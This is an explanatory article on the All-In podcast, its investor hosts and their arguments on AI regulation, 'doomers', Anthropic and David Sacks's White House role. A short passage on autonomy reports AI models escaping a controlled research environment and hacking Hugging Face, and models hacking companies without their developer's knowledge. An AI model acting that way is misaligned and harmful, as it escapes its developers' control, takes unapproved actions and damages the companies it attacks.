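# The All-In Podcast and Summit in the politics of AI

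## The podcast, its hosts and its guests

*All-In* is an American podcast about technology, business and politics. Its hosts are the technology investors Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, who started it in March 2020. Since 2022 they have also run a yearly conference, the All-In Summit. The show has become a leading platform for accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible, with few legal restraints. Accelerationists often dismiss people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe as "doomers". Many also distrust effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort and is a major funder of AI safety work. Sacks was also the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026.

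### Four investors and a poker game

The hosts played poker together before they began recording the show in the first weeks of the pandemic, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025) in the Wall Street Journal. They call one another "the besties". In a normal episode, Calacanis moderates a conversation about the week's news, with some teasing about holidays and money, and often a guest. Other episodes are a single long interview or a recording from the summit. Play Podcasts, a directory, counted 375 episodes by May 2026, with a median length of an hour and 24 minutes. AI now comes up often, and the three latest regular episodes listed on All-In's website at the end of August 2026 all dealt with it.

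According to the newsletter Newcomer, Calacanis made his name as a combative technology reporter, and then a very early stake in Uber made him one of the best-known angel investors (people who put their own money into very young companies). He is the most likely of the four hosts to bring up people a technology may hurt, such as the musicians and writers whose work AI companies use for training.

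Friedberg is a former Google executive who sold a company to Monsanto for $1.1 billion and now runs Ohalo, an agricultural technology firm. His interest in AI leans towards science, and he dislikes the idea of government auditors inspecting models. Sacks was the first chief operating officer of PayPal, co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and bought early into Uber, SpaceX and Slack. On the show he has tended to ask about competition, for example how a company that keeps its models private can stay ahead of free ones.

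Palihapitiya helped build Facebook as an executive and then founded the investment firm Social Capital. He became famous for SPACs, shell companies that raise money on the stock market and then look for a private business to merge with. In June 2026 he conceded in an interview with Axios that his incentives in those deals had been "grossly misaligned" (Constantin 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*). His largest known stake in AI has been in hardware.

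### Groq

Groq, founded in 2016, designs chips for inference, which means running AI models after they have been trained. It is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Most of the industry uses graphics processors, or GPUs, for both training and inference, and Nvidia sells nearly all of the high-end ones. Groq bet that a specialised chip could deliver answers to users faster and for less money. Social Capital invested $10 million in 2017 and another $52.3 million the next year, which gave it close to a third of the company, according to Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Looks Set To Make A Windfall* (2025). Palihapitiya sat on the board until 2021.

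Groq drew little attention for years, until it went viral in February 2024. Its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, told Fortune (2024) that this was "100% a game changer". That month All-In released *Nvidia smashes earnings (again), Google's Woke AI disaster, Groq's LPU breakthrough*, an episode with 25 minutes on Nvidia's results followed by 22 on Groq's "big week" and how its chips differ from GPUs. According to Shortform, which publishes podcast summaries, Calacanis and Palihapitiya emphasized the interest from developers and large companies, and the discussion mentioned 3,000 customers within days. Listeners got a useful lesson in the economics of inference, but they were also hearing about a challenger to Nvidia from Palihapitiya, whose firm had invested more than $62 million in it.

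Groq raised $640 million that August at a valuation of $2.8 billion, but its sales lagged far behind the excitement about the company. Liu (2026) reported for Forbes, in *We Almost Didn't Do It*, that Groq had revenue of $3 million and lost $88 million in 2023, and that by the end of 2025 its annual revenue was closer to $100 million than to the $2 billion it had first projected.

On Christmas Eve 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a licence to Groq's technology and for most of its staff. Groq announced that the licence was non-exclusive, that Ross and the company's president would move to Nvidia, and that Groq would remain an independent company. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that it had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name", and suggested that the two firms had structured the deal this way to avoid an antitrust review. In March 2026 Nvidia announced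 a product built around Groq's chips.

Liu names Social Capital among the big winners and puts its stake at about the same size as Ross's, which she estimates at 9%. Ross received about $950 million in cash after tax. The show's 2024 technical case for Groq held up well enough for Nvidia, the market leader, to buy the company, but the commercial case for Groq as a rival to Nvidia did not hold up.

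### Audience and business

Each episode draws about 750,000 downloads and YouTube views, according to figures from the research firm Podscribe that Sayre and Simonetti published in July 2025. That put *All-In* among the hundred biggest podcasts in the United States. Play Podcasts lists 107 episodes for 2025, so if that average held all year, the monthly total would be between six and seven million. These are counts of plays, and someone who plays every episode may account for eight or nine a month.

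The hosts earn money from the show directly and, probably more importantly, indirectly. Direct income includes the summit and merchandise. The 2024 summit drew 1,950 people at $7,500 each, or about $14.6 million if everyone paid full price. In June 2025 the show released 7,500 bottles of its own tequila at $1,200 each, or $9 million at list price, and they sold out within 48 hours.

The indirect return is harder to measure. Venture capitalists compete to hear about promising start-ups early, and they raise their funds from limited partners, the institutions and rich individuals who supply most of the money. In *The 'All-In' Hosts Make the Leap from Investors to Influencers*, Julia Black of The Information quotes a person familiar with the production who said the hosts used the podcast "as a way to get deal flow" and to win recognition from limited partners. Black thought the podcast had worked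 better than the in-house media of firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, and that it had distracted attention from a weak couple of years in the hosts' day jobs. One anonymous source is weak evidence of four people's motives, but the incentive is clear.

The show also lets its hosts do without reporters. When Jon Steinberg, an editor at The Information, asked for an interview in August 2022, Calacanis answered that they would "let the pod speak for itself". A week later the hosts discussed such requests on air, and Sacks predicted a "hit piece". More than a year later, Black sent the hosts her findings for comment, and they replied with poop emojis. Steinberg still called the podcast "genuinely interesting and entertaining".

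### The summits and the turn to Trump

About 700 founders and investors attended the first summit, held at a concert hall in Miami Beach in May 2022. Speakers included Musk, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley and Ryan Petersen, who runs a freight company. The statistician Nate Silver gave a talk on how gamblers think. In September 2023 the event moved to Royce Hall at the University of California, Los Angeles. Musk spoke again, alongside speakers largely from finance and technology, including the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

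One attendee wrote that the third summit, in September 2024, was "part political rally, part think tank". Musk returned, and the speakers now included the investor Peter Thiel and JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president.

Politics had entered the show well before that. In January 2023, Nitish Pahwa complained in Slate that the hosts kept falling back on familiar conservative talking points. The hosts had earlier been among Donald Trump's critics, but the turn to Trump became public in the spring of 2024. An episode that also covered his criminal conviction in New York included a segment of about 16 minutes titled "Why Sacks and Chamath are hosting a Trump fundraiser". Sacks held the event in San Francisco in early June, and it raised about $12 million. Trump came on the show that year, complimented Sacks on his house and discussed taxes and foreign policy. In July Sacks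 spoke at the Republican National Convention, where he attacked conditions in San Francisco. Calacanis disagreed with the turn to Trump but remained the show's moderator. After the election Trump appointed Sacks to the White House post.

The 2025 summit, back in Los Angeles at about the same price, again devoted more time to politics and public policy. Its speakers included two executives with large AI businesses, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and Joe Tsai of Alibaba, the Chinese group behind the Qwen models. People at the event told Zoë Bernard, who profiled the show for Vanity Fair, that it had helped to make conservative politics socially acceptable in Silicon Valley. People who pay $7,500 to attend are not a neutral sample, and many other factors were pushing technology investors to the right in those years. Still, by the summer of 2025 cabinet secretaries and senators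 had become frequent guests, and that July the hosts shared a Washington stage with Vance and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the launch of the administration's AI Action Plan, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Sam Altman, May 2024

An hour on the podcast can give a guest a friendly reception and time to explain a position. The interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is a good example because the hosts had real questions for him. Calacanis opens by recalling that he and Altman met almost 20 years earlier and were in the same first class of "scouts", founders who invested small sums on behalf of the venture firm Sequoia. The interview closes with an invitation to come back to the poker game. All-In's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman* shows that Altman also had time to set out a position on regulation that a news report would have cut to a sentence.

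Altman expected that frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, would soon be able to cause "significant global harm". He wanted "some sort of international agency", patterned on the oversight of nuclear weapons, to ensure that these models underwent reasonable safety testing. The tests would check whether a model could, for example, design and release a biological weapon without human help, or improve itself repeatedly. He compared them to aircraft certification, in which inspectors put the aircraft through a set of trials. Testers would examine what a model does, without having to read its code.

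He was also concerned by most of the bills he had seen in California, had "a general fear of the states all doing this themselves", and was "super nervous about regulatory overreach". He preferred an agency to detailed statutes because he thought anything legislators wrote down would be wrong within 12 months. He was not worried that models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, would cause a catastrophe.

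Calacanis raised the objection to Altman that rules of this kind could amount to regulatory capture, in which an established firm shapes the law to burden its smaller competitors. Altman replied that he would be content with a rule covering only models trained on computers that cost more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, which would leave start-ups alone. That answers the concern about start-ups, but such a high threshold might also exempt OpenAI's own current models, and none of the hosts asked about this. Friedberg also challenged Altman, saying he feared that government audits would bring on something like a dark age, and Altman largely agreed.

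The press picked up the first half of Altman's stated view. Windows Central led with his call for an international agency and airline-style safety tests. The headline presented him as an advocate of regulation, although he had spent about as long arguing against the bills then under consideration.

Palihapitiya also asked Altman what would make computing cheaper and faster, observing that Nvidia's chip output limited all the AI companies. As an investor in Groq, he had a financial interest in the answer. Altman said that he expected large gains from better algorithms and would not count on a breakthrough in chips. OpenAI later considered Groq's chips for some of its work, according to press reports that Warren and Blumenthal cite, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal.

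### Elon Musk and the OpenAI lawsuit

Musk is closer to the hosts than Altman is. Sacks was an early investor in SpaceX. Calacanis belongs to Musk's inner circle and advised him on buying Twitter. Musk spoke at each of the first three summits. These ties visibly affected the podcast's coverage in June 2025, when Musk fell out with Trump over a spending bill. Sayre and Simonetti noted that the hosts at first did not discuss the quarrel, though it was then the biggest story in their field, and took it up in July only after it had flared up again. Calacanis introduced it as "a bit of back and forth between two of our friends".

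The hosts also had a friend on each side of Musk's dispute with OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and given it $38 million, and he accused Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He was already suing when Altman came on the show. The hosts did not ask about the lawsuit, and after Altman left they explained that he would have declined to comment and the question would have wasted limited time. Calacanis added that guests do not see questions in advance and cannot edit the interview.

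They did discuss the substance of the complaint. Calacanis asked why an organisation that had promised openness had closed its models, and mentioned the cynical reading that this was simply "a capitalistic move". He also asked whether the board had fired Altman in November 2023 because it distrusted his outside deals. Altman answered that any device or chip venture would belong to OpenAI. Calacanis afterwards presented this answer to listeners as breaking news.

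On the subject of money, though, the hosts were gentler than a neutral interviewer would have been. Altman held no equity in OpenAI, and he explained that its nonprofit board had needed a majority of members without a financial interest. Sacks asked why the board had not given him a large grant of stock options "like you deserve". Sacks is a friend of Musk's, and one of the central issues in Musk's case against OpenAI was whether its leaders should profit from a charity. The *All-In* hosts seem to be warm towards whoever they are interviewing.

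Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a federal jury in Oakland in 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict on 18 May, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, Fortune (2026) noted. The two sides disagreed about when the three-year limit for suing began. OpenAI counted from earlier events, noting that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that its for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its cap on profits, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The jurors also cleared Microsoft because Musk had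 sued too late. Musk responded that "the only question is WHEN they did it" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The Decoder (2026) reported.

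## The hosts' arguments about AI risk and regulation

### Rules and small companies

When Calacanis asked Altman about regulatory capture, he raised an objection that Sacks has since made many times. Complying with a safety rule can cost a company of fifty people about as much as a company of five thousand, which makes it a greater burden for the smaller company. Large companies also have the lobbyists to shape the rule. A law meant to protect the public can therefore protect large companies from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting the makers of new drugs design the approval process for cheap generic copies.

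California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is a useful test of the hosts' arguments. In its final form, the bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

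The legislature was considering the bill when Friedberg told Altman that he feared government audits. An earlier draft would have created a state agency for frontier models, but legislators removed the agency that August, and the final text left auditing to private firms. Very few start-ups spend $100 million on one training run, so the bill's threshold removes most of the concern about them. But many start-ups build on models that bigger companies give away, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing them.

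The capture theory also fits poorly with who supported and who opposed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Musk supported it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said after the August changes that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

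### Sacks against Anthropic

A year later Sacks made the same argument against Anthropic. The company had backed SB 53, a milder California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. Then Clark (2025), one of its founders, compared humanity in *Import AI 431* to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds the creatures in the dark are real. Sacks answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

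Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal that stressed common ground with Vance, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The best evidence for Anthropic is that SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which suggests the law is not meant to crush start-ups.

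The quarrel resumed in August 2026. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic denied that Amodei had said anything like this. Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and repeated the accusation of regulatory capture. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, usually by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget.

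Sacks then warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such constraint. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that San Francisco's restaurants follow plenty of rules and that more than 3,000 of them still compete. He added that China's laws on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. Kahn's restaurant example is a good reply to the claim that regulation ends competition, but a weaker reply to the complaint about queues, because a few months' delay can leave an AI model out of date.

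By autumn the argument had narrowed to where the thresholds for regulation should be set. In June Anthropic had proposed mandatory independent testing, with power for the government to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal applied to models above 10²⁵ FLOPs whose developers earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In October Sacks wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic was going around Congress and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A draft that Politico obtained was narrower on blocking, allowing it only for models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over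 $1 billion* (2026).

Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the labs with the access of an employee
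- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- pacing the frontier as a whole

Sacks replied the same day that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used for today's leading models, and that smaller developers would bear the cost, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

He has a point about the computing threshold, which is a tenth of the one in SB 1047 two years earlier, and more developers will cross it as computing gets cheaper. But the June proposal covered only developers that were also large. If a final law keeps that condition, small firms will stay exempt however much computing they use, but Sacks's warning becomes serious if Congress drops it. The two sides are closer than the talk of a DMV suggests, since Sacks has conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

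His case is stronger on open models, which anyone can download and modify. In July he argued on the show that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, as ChinaTechNews (2026) reported in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*. He cited Cursor and Thinking Machines, two American firms that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. An exemption for small companies does not help a start-up if the model it depends on is blocked. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but most of the details are still unsettled.

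### Who pays for the warnings

Sacks also argues that the fear of AI is manufactured. In his account, rich effective altruists fund groups that warn of catastrophe, and those groups pass their warnings to the press and politicians, which leads the public to distrust AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he called this the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and put its funding at $1 billion. He named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among the backers.

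Moskovitz's foundation has indeed given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety work. That is a good reason to check whether the organisations raising the alarm are independent of one another, but it can't settle whether the alarm is justified. Sacks's side has money too. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that he has endorsed an operation of more than $100 million against candidates who favour tougher rules. Amodei explains the public's mood more simply, saying that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

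Many people in Silicon Valley saw the OpenAI board crisis as proof of the movement's power. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruist organisations, so the affair could easily look like an ideological coup.

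The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's firing for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board. Calacanis's question to Altman in May 2024, about whether the board had distrusted his outside deals, fits this evidence better than the talk of a coup does.

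The argument resumed in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI "could kill us all", according to The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Basu writes that the hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the uproar as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

Goertzel (2026), a veteran AI researcher, makes the same case in more detail in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He says Coxon belonged to the movement before working at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that its network helped him choose his moment. If so, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because he did not change his mind after seeing something alarming inside a lab. But Goertzel also thinks the fear is heartfelt, and Coxon left two months before his shares vested. People who believe in a danger tend to organise and seek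 publicity, whether or not they are right about it.

### Have events refuted the doomers?

Sacks made a more direct case on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in a post that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that the top models instead performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. Readers can now check several of the post's claims.

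**Competition.** Sacks counted five American companies "vigorously competing on frontier models". Thirteen months later, he described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with Bloomberg, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The leading models no longer always perform at similar levels. Kahn describes a test in August 2026 in which models had to work out the hidden rules of 70 games. Claude Opus 5 solved 20% of the hardest group, and the other models solved less than 5%. Still, no company has shut the others out. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

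Sacks expected different models to become good at different things, rather than one model becoming all-knowing. Coding tools have driven much of Anthropic's growth, which fits his prediction. But the company's general-purpose model also led on the games, so strength in one area has not meant weakness elsewhere.

**Open models and applications.** Sacks predicted a major role for cheap open models and for companies that adapt AI to particular jobs. This prediction has held up well. Cursor, for example, built its coding product on the open model Kimi K2.5. His estimate that open models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost was a rule of thumb, and the actual figures depend on the task.

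**Autonomy.** Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check the output. Later events count against this claim more than the others. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter from members of Congress to Anthropic about three cases in which its models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Sacks could reply that the models were still working on tasks humans had given them, but they took serious steps their developers had not approved, which is much of what people mean by losing control.

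The sudden take-off to a single dominant system has not happened. But Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, so it is speeding up its own development to some degree. In September he wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He has an interest in how people see his products, but his account is hard to reconcile with the calm picture of August 2025.

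Sacks did add that the situation "could change". The bigger weakness is in the inference, because a race between several companies counts against only one scenario, in which a single AI takes over. It doesn't protect against someone using a model to make a biological weapon, and it may encourage companies to cut corners on safety.

### Gemini and the fear of censorship

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War and American founding fathers who were not white. Google stopped the model from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. *All-In* put "Google's Woke AI disaster" in the title of that week's episode.

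Sacks has since used cases like this to argue more broadly that people will increasingly learn about the world from a few AI models, that company staff decide in the name of safety what those models may say, and that governments can pressure those staff. In the August 2025 post he wrote that the most likely AI dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power", and compared it to officials' pressure on Twitter to remove posts. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarises the Republican version of this argument, in which state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" force developers to build political views into their models.

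Gemini is a poor example of this because no law made Google do it. The company made a bad product decision, and public ridicule led it to back down within days. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination mainly covers decisions such as hiring and lending, though a cautious developer might well restrict a chatbot's answers. SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and major damage and had no rules on political speech.

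The worry about concentrated power is better founded. An agency that can block a model for safety reasons could interpret "safety" too broadly, and a narrow legal definition of harm is the obvious protection. The danger exists whichever party is in power. The Trump administration's order against "woke AI", for example, uses government purchasing to influence what models output.

### Jobs

Sacks called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. He argued that a person has to supply the context, check the result and repeat the process several times before a business gets anything useful. In his view, AI therefore does the middle of a job while people do the beginning and end, and workers have more to fear from a colleague who uses AI well than from AI itself.

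Palihapitiya has also been sceptical. All-In's website lists an episode of 21 August 2026 in which he questioned the "AI doom narrative" and the hosts discussed AI's effect on jobs. Calacanis is more worried. He expects automation to displace many workers, including drivers, and thinks his co-hosts pass over this too quickly.

Employment data from 2025 gave some support to each side. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption across the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true if employers stop hiring beginners before they dismiss existing staff.

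Mass unemployment had not arrived by then, so Sacks was right about the short run. His explanation looks weaker now because it assumed that models need constant supervision, and they need less every year. If AI can handle the beginning and end of a job as well as the middle, the same reasoning implies that fewer people will keep their jobs.

### Slowing down without permission

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. "A race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), could make the risks worse. He also asked the government for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could hold safety talks. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

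Sacks answered that the companies asking for a slowdown are the ones at the frontier, so they can slow down themselves. He told them the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He argued that product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from defective goods, already gave them a reason to be careful. He told CBS News that he thought the wider alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

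There is some truth in this. A company that says its product may be catastrophic should take precautions without waiting for Congress. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer, without needing a new law.

A long slowdown is harder because a lab that holds back alone loses customers, staff and investors to rivals that keep advancing. It therefore wants its rivals to commit too, but antitrust law exists to stop this sort of agreement among competitors to hold back products. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Sacks's advice to "agree not to build it" could get the companies into legal trouble if they followed it together.

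Liability also has gaps. It works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, but a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. Constantin points out that the European Union has settled that question by applying strict liability to software from 9 December 2026.

Karpf accepts Amodei's point about the race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning. That objection applies at least as strongly to Sacks's plan, which leaves the pace to the companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that even a slowdown across the United States would be too short without an agreement with China. In August, Sacks said that waiting for government approval would handicap America against China. But in September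 he told America's two leading labs to go ahead and slow down, even though a voluntary delay would lose just as much time.

### Friedberg, and where the hosts differ

Friedberg has mostly objected to inspection by government officials, and Altman's idea of testing only a model's behaviour met part of that objection. In the August 2026 episode in which Palihapitiya questioned the doom narrative, Friedberg also discussed safety and transparency, and the hosts talked about self-regulatory organisations. These are industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their members, as FINRA does for American stockbrokers. Such a body could suit someone who wants more openness about AI but distrusts government auditors, though it would need some power over companies that refuse to join.

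Sacks has moved further towards supporting audits than his rhetoric suggests. In the September interview that 凤凰网 relayed, he called transparency and auditing standards a good idea, provided that the auditors were independent of the AI companies. He had also questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Since Friedberg rejects government inspectors and Sacks has doubts about the best-known private evaluator, it is unclear who would do the audits.

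Calacanis differs from the other hosts mainly in worrying more about the people who may lose out because of AI. He also often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation. He agrees with the other hosts on AI's importance, and Basu describes him as the show's outlier only in politics.

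## David Sacks's AI policies in the White House

Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Sacks held the post, officially Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, from January 2025 to 26 March 2026. It did not require Senate confirmation. As a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep a private job, he could keep investing and co-hosting *All-In*.

The law limits special government employees such as Sacks to 130 days of work in any 365. Any day with more than trivial work counts, as a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) pointed out. The Daily Signal reported that Sacks did not serve his days consecutively. Since 130 days is about half a working year, a part-time adviser could stay for 14 months without exceeding the limit. That would be difficult, though, for someone The Verge called "a key architect" of the White House's AI policy,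 in an article the Institute for Family Studies reposted as *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). Sacks said on leaving that his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Reuters. He still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose remit is wider than AI.

Sriram Krishnan did much of the daily policy work. Trump had also announced his appointment, as senior policy adviser for AI, in December 2024. Krishnan had worked at Facebook and Twitter and been a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. He was "instrumental" in the December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*. He stayed until the end of June 2026, three months longer than Sacks. Ryan Baasch, a White House aide who had worked with both men on Capitol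 Hill, then continued their approach, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

### The race with China

Sacks bases his policies on the premise that the main danger in AI is losing to China, and that catastrophic risk matters much less. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan said the race covered the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and that winning meant getting most of the world to use the American one.

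The case for limiting chip exports depends on this definition. If market share decides the race, the United States loses ground whenever a rule stops an American company from selling to a willing customer, but if the winner is whoever first builds a far more capable system, it makes more sense to limit exports of the best chips. People who share Sacks's worry about China can therefore disagree with almost everything he did about it.

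**Biden's order.** In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. When *All-In* discussed the order that November, Friedberg objected that it regulated methods rather than outcomes. Sacks feared that the software industry, which had grown without needing the government's permission, would now need it.

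Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The Republican platform had promised this five months before Trump appointed Sacks, so Sacks can't take sole credit for it. Sacks's documented role came three days later, when Trump signed a new order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Under that order, Sacks and the president's science and national security advisers had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and write an action plan within 180 days.

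Some testing continued by agreement after the reporting duty ended. In May 2026, Krishnan helped broker a deal in which Google, Microsoft and xAI gave the government early access to their models, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. The administration had restored part of what it had repealed, but on a voluntary basis.

Governments met in Paris in February 2025 for the third in a series of AI summits that had begun in Britain with a focus on safety. Vance told them that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Sacks makes the same regulatory capture argument on the podcast. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United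 States and Britain refused. Krishnan was in the American delegation, but the speech and the refusal were the administration's acts, and the similar language is weak evidence that Sacks was behind them.

On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of only about $5.6 million for the model R1 was built on. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

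Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* quotes him describing a student model that asks a parent model millions of questions and learns to mimic its reasoning. Nolan (2025) reports in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that Sacks did not describe the evidence and that OpenAI declined to give details.

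DeepSeek's researchers denied Sacks's claim, telling *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company conceded that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it had not included this material on purpose, so it conceded much less than Sacks had alleged.

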